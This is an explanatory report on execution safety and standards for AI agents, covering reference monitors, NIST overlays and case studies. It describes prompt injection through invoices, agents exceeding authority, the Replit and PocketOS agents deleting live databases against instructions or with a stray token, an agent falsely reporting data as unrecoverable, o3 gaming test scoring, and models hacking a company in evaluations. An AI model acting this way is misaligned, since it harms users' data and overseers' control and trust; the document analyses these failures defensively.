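# Execution Safety as an Industry Standard for AI Agents: The Arguments, the Contents and the Possible Owners

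## What execution safety means and what kinds of standard exist

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies use agents to send payments, change databases and run code. Execution safety means that, whatever the model decides, an agent's actions stay within the authority people have granted it, and people can stop, trace and, where possible, reverse those actions. Execution controls are the mechanisms outside the model that allow, block, limit, record or reverse what an agent does.

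Some people who work on agent security want a separate industry standard for these controls, some would extend the security standards that companies already follow, and others would wait. They disagree partly because "execution safety" has no settled meaning and "standard" can mean at least five different things.

### One payment, from request to effect

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. A company's accounts agent needs only the first three to pay a supplier's invoice that arrives by email.

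The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness, the software around the model, passes it the text of the invoice along with its instructions and the tools it may use. Because the invoice and the instructions both reach the model as text, the agent may follow a line that a fraudster has written into the invoice telling it to pay a different account. Planting instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes, is called prompt injection. The same attack on a chatbot may produce misleading text, but Qi and colleagues point out that it can make an agent with tools run code, leak data or take actions that nobody can reverse. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

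Suppose the invoice is genuine. The model matches it to a purchase order and issues a tool call, a structured request to outside software, to transfer a specific sum to a specific account. No money has moved yet. The tool call has fixed fields, so an ordinary program can read the amount and the payee without interpreting prose.

The harness then checks the call against a policy, a set of machine-readable rules that permit some actions, forbid others and hold the rest at an approval gate until a person decides. Security engineers usually separate the component that evaluates the rules (the policy decision point) from the component that carries out the decision (the policy enforcement point), so that a company can change its rules without rewriting its payment software.

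The agent's access rights matter too. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The accounts agent needs to pay approved suppliers, but it does not need to add new ones or read the payroll. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security chiefs, recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task, with a second check at the system the agent is trying to affect.

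Finally the bank executes the transfer. The execution boundary is the last point at which anything could have refused it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this boundary for particular kinds of action and particular routes. It is at the harness if the harness makes the final check, or at the bank if the bank applies its own limit. Whether every route to a payment crosses the boundary depends on how the company has set up its systems, and the paper leaves that question to whoever deploys the agent. An agent that can also open a command line and find the banking key there has a second route that the harness never checks.

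An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it. In OpenAI's version of the invoice example, the agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may both be within the rules, so a policy that checks only those could allow the payment, however strictly the harness enforced it. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would notice the new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules, but the agent may infer that renewal serves its task and go ahead. OpenAI proposes tying authority to the task and requiring independent approval before new commitments.

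### What execution safety leaves out

Developers train models to refuse bad requests and ignore planted instructions. This usefully reduces the number of bad tool calls, but the protection fails when the model does not comply, whereas execution controls have to work even then. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same input as untrusted data, so the data can override the rule however good the wording or the training.

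OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold that the payment system applies, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reads the request and recommends escalation. It advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

Filtering a model's input and output text also falls short. NHIMG's *Execution Safety*, a glossary entry from a group that trains security staff to manage the accounts and keys software uses, describes the most common mistake as blocking bad text while leaving tool access, approvals and side effects unrestricted.

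Execution safety is also different from reliability. An agent may handle nearly every invoice correctly and still have no limits on what it can do with the one it gets wrong. Conversely, execution controls can work even when the agent is unreliable. OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads a malicious instruction in a code repository. The agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, but it has no authority to merge that change, so the damage stops before production. Nor does execution safety make an action correct. A duplicate invoice from an approved supplier, for an ordinary amount, can pass every check.

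Execution safety has no agreed definition. NHIMG describes it first as a control problem and then as a set of controls, and acknowledges that the concept is still changing and that no single standard governs it. Other writers call much the same thing "runtime governance" or "runtime enforcement", where "runtime" means while the system is operating rather than being built. "Enforcement" tends to suggest blocking, while "governance" often includes who owns an agent and who answers for it. Whether a standard treats execution safety as a property or as a set of controls affects how compliance is checked. A tester can try to break a property on a running system, whereas an auditor can check controls against a list. A company might have every control on that list and still have an agent that pays a fraudster.

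### The reference monitor

The idea of an independent checker between a program and the resources it acts on is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked for a research plan. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An agent that has read an invoice containing malicious instructions is in much the same position as that user, because it has valid credentials, may be able to run code, and may be acting on an outsider's instructions.

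The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program or its user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might touch, and the permitted operations in the cells. The accounts agent's row might have "read" under invoices, "pay" under approved suppliers and nothing under payroll.

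Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always run. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must resist tampering, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson was sceptical of hired attack teams on similar grounds: when such a team fails to break in, the security of the system is simply unknown.

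Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checker, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Nor was it safe from tampering, since attack teams had already broken in several times.

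Researchers now apply the same design to agents. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor holds each tool call before it runs and computes the state it would produce, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the current state, *t* is the proposed call and Δ is the rule for how calls change the state. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, keeps *s* and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Because the monitor tracks the state, it can enforce rules that can't be checked from a single call, such as a ceiling on the day's total payments.

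Anderson's requirements are hard to meet here as well. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a checker for agents' tool calls that runs inside an operating system. Its author first claimed that it covered all 123 paths from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after building a better counting tool and finding 59 paths, of which 43 went through a check. Full coverage also requires isolation, meaning the agent must have no other way to act (*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, 2026). A company that uses a second language model as its checker cannot meet the third requirement, since nobody can test such a model completely. *Ring-0 by Default* also objects that such a model still reads text the agent controls.

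The Air Force panel could largely set aside a further difficulty, because file permissions are fairly clear. Whether a payment is authorised may depend on what the user meant and on where the agent got its information. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of the agent's system, starts from the problem that a checker that can answer only yes or no, and cannot fully determine intent or origin, will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. The subscription renewal is one such case. Anderson's concept also assumed that the system had correctly identified its users and that others were handling physical security and communications.

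### Five things people call standards

A call for "a standard" for execution safety could be a call for any of the following.

| Kind | What it lays down | What it might mean for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | Exact behaviour or data formats, so that separately built products work together and a tester can check them | The fields a payment request must contain, and when the checker must refuse it |
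| Control catalogue | A list of security measures from which organisations select | Restrict the agent's access; log its payments |
| Management-system standard | How an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects faults | A named owner for the agent and a regular review of its errors |
| Certification scheme | Who may test, against which requirements, and what the certificate covers | A laboratory tests one version of the payment checker and certifies it |
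| Government guidance | Advice from a public body | A recommendation that a person approve every new payee |

Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company in Chengdu, have written a proposal of the first kind. It sets the conditions under which one fully specified action may receive permission to run, and it comes with tests. Their example program, which handles financial transfers, gave the specified result on 34 fixed cases and on 15 further checks of how permissions change and expire. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one effect. They present this as evidence that the specification can run and do not claim that it is ready for production. The proposal has the form of a standard, but it will not be one in practice unless other companies or a recognised body adopt it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it cites a draft on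 agent authentication, which it labels as work in progress and not a standard of the IETF, the body that writes the internet's protocols.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes control catalogues, and its main one is SP 800-53. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write overlays, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to one kind of system. Two of the proposed overlays cover agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. NIST also houses CAISSI, whose duties include developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

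"Super Intelligence" in these titles means ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", and US agencies are now supposed to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Researchers, by contrast, generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. CAISSI was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until that autumn, and the overlays project changed its name on 20 October. NIST did not change its older documents, so both sets of names are in use. In December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand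 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI". The text that follows also uses "AI", except in titles and official names.

Certification under a management-system standard, of which ISO/IEC 27001 for information security is the best known, covers a company's procedures. It does not show that the check on a particular agent's payments works. Showing that requires examining the product. Conformity assessment is the testing, auditing or certification used to show that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it can only be as exact as the standard's wording. A laboratory can test whether a checker refuses a payment when the payee has changed since approval, but a requirement to manage agent risks appropriately gives it much less to test against.

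### Voluntary, contractual and legal force

None of these documents is binding on its own. A standard is voluntary when a company follows it because it sees some advantage, such as fewer incidents or easier sales. It becomes contractual when a customer, an insurer or a business partner makes it a condition of the deal. Card networks, for example, require any shop that takes cards to accept the industry's data security rules, and a breach can cost the shop money or end its ability to take cards.

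A standard gets legal force from a statute or a regulator. A law may name a standard outright. The European Union often takes a softer approach, in which the law states general requirements and a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to have met them. The company may comply some other way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

The same standard can be mandatory for some organizations and voluntary for others. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their information systems, while most private companies can choose whether to use it, unless they want a government contract that requires it.

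## The case for a common standard

The case for a common standard is that agents that move money or delete data need controls outside the model, and that companies would get better controls from a shared standard than by each devising its own. There is far more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Why training is not enough

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding responses that people prefer, or that a second model predicts people would prefer. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that this can only make a model tend to behave safely. The reward is a statistical estimate of what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough begins to exploit the differences between the two. Training data is also limited. One well-known set contains 161,000 comparisons between responses, whereas deployed agents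 face an endless supply of requests and documents, some of them from attackers.

A rule in the harness, such as a list of approved suppliers, does not depend on what the model has learned. Ng and colleagues accept that agents can get round rules too, but argue that somebody can see the violation and fix the rule within hours, while a fault from training may go unnoticed and get worse. They probably overstate how visible the failures are, since a duplicate invoice may not break any rule. Their point about repair is stronger, because changing a payment limit is much quicker than retraining a model.

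Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, makes the same argument more bluntly, saying that the agent can guess but the layer that carries out its actions cannot. Ewing, who builds a product of this kind, goes too far in dismissing guardrails that work on probabilities as structurally useless. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, cites ToolSafe, an experiment in which guardrails that examined each step of an agent's work cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average. That is a valuable reduction, but it leaves about a third of the harmful calls, which is too many if nothing else protects the company's bank account.

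Enforceable limits also cover less than Ewing suggests. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a program can check that a vendor is on the approved list, or that a person has signed off an order above €5,000, because the facts are available before the order goes out and the rule is exact. It can't check that the agent ranks suppliers fairly. So the argument works best for actions that have clear limits and are hard to undo, such as many payments and deletions.

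### What Ng and colleagues counted

Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and recorded which part of a harness, if any, could have stopped each one. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, mainly to the system's own goals.

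The figure of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ng and colleagues both coded the incidents and made the argument, and they assumed the harness would work. Their list of controls includes filters on a model's input and output, which are not execution controls in the sense used here. Because they started from reported failures, they could not count the cases in which a company had such controls and the controls failed anyway. They describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not proof of what caused each incident.

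Several of their cases also involve chatbots that only produced text. The survey starts with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within a day. A companion audit covers 32 cases in which a system presented false or broken work as correct or complete. It includes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, a support bot at the coding company Cursor that invented a limit on devices, and a New York City chatbot that misstated the city's own regulations. An execution control would have had no action to block in any of these chatbot cases. Checking the answer against the real policy might have helped, but that is a different kind of safeguard. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger set from the security company Cyera, is more relevant, with 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, so it has a reason to count generously.

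Ng and colleagues also audited 12 agent systems to see whether each requires evidence before it accepts a task as done. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, for example, the harness could rerun the project's tests instead of relying on that report. An agent's own report is weak evidence, and Ng and colleagues cite tests by METR, a research group, in which OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in all 21 attempts at one task.

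Only two of the 12 systems documented such a check: GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies largely on tests written by each project's developers, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark, not a product. Four more had partial checks. Yet 11 of the 12 recorded the output of their tools and nine recorded changes to files, so most already kept records that such a check could use. The audit covers only what vendors had published, so some may have had checks they did not describe. A check at the end of a task also comes too late to stop a deletion, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. Preventing one requires a permission check, an approval gate or an isolated workspace beforehand.

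The last count by Ng and colleagues covers the titles of all 28,560 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2023 and 2025. Of the papers they classed as alignment work, roughly 58–64% concerned training and 5–8% concerned controls in deployment, a ratio of between 8 and 12 to one. These figures are estimates based on keywords, and some conference listings were incomplete. They measure what machine-learning researchers publish at these conferences, not what companies build. The count leaves out computer-security conferences, where work on access control would more naturally appear, and Ng and colleagues note that much deployment work is published in product documentation and technical reports.

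### Incidents in deployment

Individual incidents give a better idea of what a standard might have changed, particularly when the people involved have published their own accounts.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the community he founded for business-software companies. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to SaaStr, the team had not realised that development and live data shared a single database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and Replit had no way to enforce the freeze. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it by hand, according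 to Fortune (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible," in a post that NDTV reproduced. The company promised separate databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now describes a development database for the agent's sessions and another for the published app.

The main missing control was least privilege, since an agent that was still building the app had no need to reach live data. Almost any standard would have required separating development from live data, which is ordinary software practice. The code freeze is less clear-cut, because a general security standard has little reason to mention a user telling an agent to stop editing. A standard for agents probably would mention it and require the harness to enforce it. SaaStr doubted that even the new planning mode enforced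 such an instruction.

**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The volume held both the live data and its backups, so the deletion removed both. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Computing's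 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had written that customers could not restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through its API took effect at once. Railway's notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that the 48-hour period now covered API deletions too.

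A narrower token, an approval gate or a delay would each have prevented the loss. Cursor's instructions to the model did include a rule against destructive commands, but nothing enforced it. Crane ends with a list of minimum controls that could almost serve as a draft standard:

- Destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.
- Customers can limit a token to particular operations, environments and resources.
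- Backups sit somewhere other than the data they protect.
- Providers publish how quickly they can recover lost data.
- Something other than the model's instructions enforces the rules.

A standard for agents would very plausibly have included most of this list. It is less certain that the standard would have applied to Railway, which did not supply the agent and whose interface treated the request like one from any script. A standard that covered only the companies that make or use agents would have left out that interface, the last place where the deletion could have been blocked. Such a standard might have required PocketOS to keep powerful tokens away from the agent, but Crane did not know that this token was powerful.

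Not every item on Crane's list would suit Railway's other customers, either. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on the interface to carry out requests immediately, so a compulsory confirmation would interrupt them. The 48-hour delay protects the data without interrupting the scripts.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the newspaper's sources alleged that engineers had let the agent make changes without oversight and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one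 service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says that no customers enquired about it. The company also denies that a second outage, which the newspaper's sources attributed to AI tools, affected AWS.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what Kiro did, but both suggest that someone or something had more access to a live system than was safe. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. A standard would almost certainly have required access limits, but it might not have prevented the outage, because a company can have a sound access policy and still set up one role wrongly. An auditor who reads only the policy will not find that mistake.

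Similar losses have continued. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported in October that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. These are press reports rather than accounts from the people involved, but if they are right, the agent had access it should not have had.

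Two better-known cases from 2026 arose in testing rather than deployment. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These cases are a reason to contain tests better, but weak evidence about what a company needs when its agent pays invoices.

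### The same controls, built separately

Someone could accept all this and still see no need for a common standard, because each company could write its own rules, as Replit, Amazon and Railway did.

All three strengthened familiar controls only after something had gone wrong. Railway had already built a 48-hour delay for people who used its dashboard, but had not extended it to the route that agents were likely to take. A shared list of requirements might have prompted someone to check that route. After its own loss, SaaStr argued that companies offering agent-built software need shared security standards like those cloud providers developed.

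Different businesses also need similar controls. A bank and a television studio will set different limits, but both have to restrict what an agent can reach, decide which actions need approval, and be able to undo mistakes. Ng and colleagues say that the main effort in checking an agent's work is defining what counts as evidence for each kind of task, which they call a one-time job. If so, it makes little sense for thousands of companies to do it separately. Ng and colleagues propose a shared format for recording what agents do, and note that four coding agents already produce logs in the same basic file type. Calling this a one-time job is optimistic, though, because companies change their software and their tasks.

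The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, found a similar gap through workshops and interviews. Organisations can increasingly describe what an agent can do, but often have no consistent way to decide what it should be allowed to do on a given task. The report offers a template for recording an agent's authority, its controls and the people responsible for it, and calls this an early contribution towards standardisation. It also points out that many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so one weakness can affect all of them.

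Koch argues that existing frameworks for managing AI leave this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, does not define a format for an agent's actions or a language for writing policies, so a company can comply with it even if its agent has no meaningful controls. Koch relied on public descriptions of the ISO standards rather than a clause-by-clause reading. The criticism applies to AI governance frameworks, while security catalogues such as SP 800-53 are more specific about access.

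There is little evidence that separate work is wasteful. None of these sources measures how much companies spend on duplicate controls or compares the results with those of a shared standard. Railway also released a fix within about a week of the deletion, faster than any standards committee would have, but the fix helped only Railway's customers.

### What buyers cannot see

Suppose a company wants to buy an agent with good execution controls. It can test how well the agent handles a few invoices. It is much harder to find out whether the agent could reach the payroll, or what it would do if someone hid instructions in an email. If buyers cannot tell good controls from bad ones, a vendor that spends money on good ones has trouble charging for them and may lose the sale to a cheaper rival with weaker controls.

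PocketOS shows how this can happen to a technically capable buyer. Crane had paid for Anthropic's flagship model and Cursor, a popular coding tool whose documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. Neither the price nor the advertising indicated what the Railway token could do. Railway's documentation did disclose that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, but Crane says this was buried. The buyer may be partly to blame for that. Even so, a company that uses a model, a coding tool and a hosting provider would have to study three sets of documentation and then work out how the products behave together.

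Researchers face the same problem. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) relied on public information about deployed agents and gave developers four weeks to correct its entries, but still found gaps in what they disclose. The audit by Ng and colleagues also scored what vendors had documented. An ordinary purchasing department is unlikely to find out more than researchers whose job is to compare agents.

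A standard could replace a vendor's general promise with a specific requirement, for example, that no token an agent can read may delete live data without a person's approval. A buyer could put that requirement in a contract without knowing how to test it. Ng and colleagues similarly call for buyers to demand logs that reveal tampering. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* warns that people could cite its entries selectively to make inadequate safety measures look legitimate, and they could misuse a badly designed certificate in the same way.

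### A benchmark of reasonable care

When an agent causes a loss, someone has to decide who pays for it. The agent cannot pay, and the World Economic Forum notes that agents have no clear legal status. Companies may have to answer for what their systems produce. For example, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot invented.

In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the usual practice in an industry is often part of the evidence. For agents, that practice is still unsettled. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane consulted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway. They could answer that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file where its agent could read it. It is unclear whether PocketOS was careless to do so, or whether Railway was careless to delete data immediately when its scripts had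 always worked that way. With an agreed standard, a judge could at least begin by asking who had failed to meet it.

Insurers would also find a benchmark useful when deciding whether to cover an agent and on what terms. Regulators would too, because a standard can supply the detail that a general law leaves out, without amending the law each time the technology changes.

This is a good argument for having a benchmark, but not necessarily a new one. GeekWire observed that the Kiro dispute raised the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong. Amazon answered that someone had misconfigured a role. A court that accepted that answer would probably turn first to ordinary access-control standards, which companies were using long before they had agents.

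## The case for extending existing security standards

Many of the failures at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon involved breaches of security rules that are older than AI agents. People who favour extending those rules see an agent as software that holds credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Companies already follow standards for limiting what such software can reach, logging what it does and responding when it causes harm. On this view, those standards need adapting, and a separate standard for agents would mostly repeat them.

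### Old mistakes with new software

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the shortcuts companies take to get agents running. Employees lend agents their own passwords. Developers give them long-lived access keys, often leave those keys unprotected in ordinary files, and grant more access than the task needs. Security staff have fought these habits for decades, and the post argues that solutions for agents will build on existing ones.

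The PocketOS deletion fits this description closely. A careless contractor or a faulty script could have done the same damage with the token the agent found.

Existing standards also cover the systems that agents act on, such as the Railway interface that carried out the deletion. NIST's SP 800-53 applies to information systems in general, so its access controls are relevant to that interface whether a request comes from an agent, a script or a person. Railway would still have had to choose to adopt SP 800-53.

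Many organisations already apply SP 800-53 and have procedures for choosing controls and checking that they work, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. A second standard would give them a second set, often for the same servers and databases. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that AI brings new challenges but does not in itself necessarily require fundamental changes to how organisations handle security, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported. Likewise, the OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI that includes extensions to the rules banks already follow for managing the risks of their models.

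### What NIST asked, and what it heard

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) asked the public how to secure agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system, such as payments and deletions. This scope excludes most chatbots. The request concentrated on risks that come from the model: prompt injection, hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective without any attacker. It set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms. NIST also asked whether some existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents.

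NIST's request for information drew more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, several trade associations and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, all took this position. NIST's own account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is similar. It reports wide agreement that agents pose novel threats, and equally wide agreement that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

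Many respondents wanted to extend existing frameworks, although NIST had asked mainly about new risks. NIST encouraged that answer by listing its existing publications and asking which frameworks were most relevant. The respondents were also self-selected, and large companies that have already paid to comply with one framework have an obvious reason to avoid another. Trade associations also wanted any guidance to be voluntary and not too prescriptive.

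Supporters of extending the existing frameworks still found them lacking. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most frequent requests included an agent overlay, a rule-based enforcement layer, least privilege, and monitoring of running agents with a way to reverse their actions. Advocates of a separate execution-safety standard want nearly the same controls, so the two camps disagree mainly about which document should contain them.

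While the comment period was still open, NIST launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, sets out three pillars:

- **Industry standards.** NIST helps industry develop standards for agents and promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST supports open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with tools and with each other.
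- **Research.** NIST studies agent security and identity.

NIST's web page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each of its three pillars. Under the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry. Under the second, the National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects. Research under the third includes security tests that could inform protocols and help consumers compare products.

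The Initiative therefore allows for either extending existing standards or writing new ones. A gap analysis might show that an existing standard needs one more paragraph, or that industry needs a new standard. The overlays are a clearer example of adaptation, because they start from existing controls.

### Adapting least privilege to an agent

SP 800-53 states its controls in general terms and leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review something. An overlay fills in some of those blanks for one kind of system, and changes or explains the wording where that system is unusual.

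The least-privilege control, AC-6, applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, so it already covers the accounts agent, which acts for the company's staff. But it includes no method for deciding what access a task needs when the software chooses its own steps.

The best guide to how NIST would answer is its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants (NIST, 2026). NIST first matches known attacks on AI to the controls that could counter them. It then identifies the controls it can assume an organisation already has, using the standard set for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to the system.

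For AC-6, the outline applies least privilege to people and to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. Organisations should consider giving each automated component a unique identity, and should restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects that the access people and software need will change over the system's life.

No agent version exists yet. Using the parts of an entry that NIST proposes, one for the accounts agent might look like this:

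| Part of the entry | Possible content for the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Attack | Instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Requirement | Give the agent only the access its current task needs, and withdraw it when the task ends |
| Blank to fill | Review the agent's access whenever someone adds a tool or changes its task |
| Discussion | Look for every credential the agent could find, including any in stray files, and not only those issued to it |
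| Related controls | Enforce access at the bank as well as in the harness (AC-3); log each payment (AU-2) |

An entry like this would have been useful to PocketOS, particularly the line about stray files. How binding it was would depend on which part of the control NIST changed. The January outline works through 11 controls as examples, and NIST did not change the requirement in any of them. For one control, it filled in a blank for how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Otherwise it revised only the discussion, which explains a control without adding to what it requires. If the agent overlay did the same, a company could give its agent one fixed set of permissions, never withdraw them, and still plausibly claim to meet AC-6.

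NIST could still go further. The outline lists rewording controls among the possible adaptations, and NIST asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

Overlays are optional. NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations can take as much or as little as they like. They may still gain some force. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect any published NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases and to be used in government purchasing and insurance.

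### What NIST has delivered

NIST (2025) proposed the overlays in a concept paper released on 14 August 2025. According to DHInsights, a health-technology publication, the paper's examples of single agents are workplace copilots and coding assistants, and systems of several agents were still at an early stage. The single-agent overlay would cover the accounts agent. If one agent read the invoices and another made the payments, the multi-agent overlay would apply and would have to deal with the authority passed between them.

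NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, it published the outline for predictive AI and set a new target for full drafts of the first two volumes: the fiscal quarter ending in June 2026. The volume on single-agent and multi-agent systems is the last of five planned, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, as updated on 20 October 2026, still listed nothing later than the January outline, and neither agent overlay was out.

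Some of the preparatory work has progressed. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The overlay team used the previous edition to match attacks to controls, so the new one could supply the first step of an agent overlay. NIST has also been deciding how to include agents in its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In a May discussion paper, NIST (2026) suggested a separate section on agents as one option. A project to demonstrate agent identity and authorisation was still being planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

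The evidence for a planned agent interoperability profile, which would help different companies' agents work together, is weaker. Meta Intelligence reports that NIST plans to publish one in the last quarter of 2026. But the same article gets the Initiative's three pillars wrong, and neither NIST's announcement nor its February page for the Initiative mentions a profile. Companies should not plan around the profile until NIST itself mentions it.

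Anyone can still apply AC-6 to an agent today, but the delays weaken the argument that extending a standard is easier because most of the work is already done. The general controls are ready, but the part written for agents may take until 2027 or later. Meanwhile, companies are interpreting the controls for themselves.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Outside the US government, companies are more likely to show their security with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The standard requires an organisation to decide which parts of its business its security management system will cover, assess the risks to information there and choose controls to reduce them. It must compare these controls with an annex of 93, which include access rights, logging and incident response, and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what is wrong.

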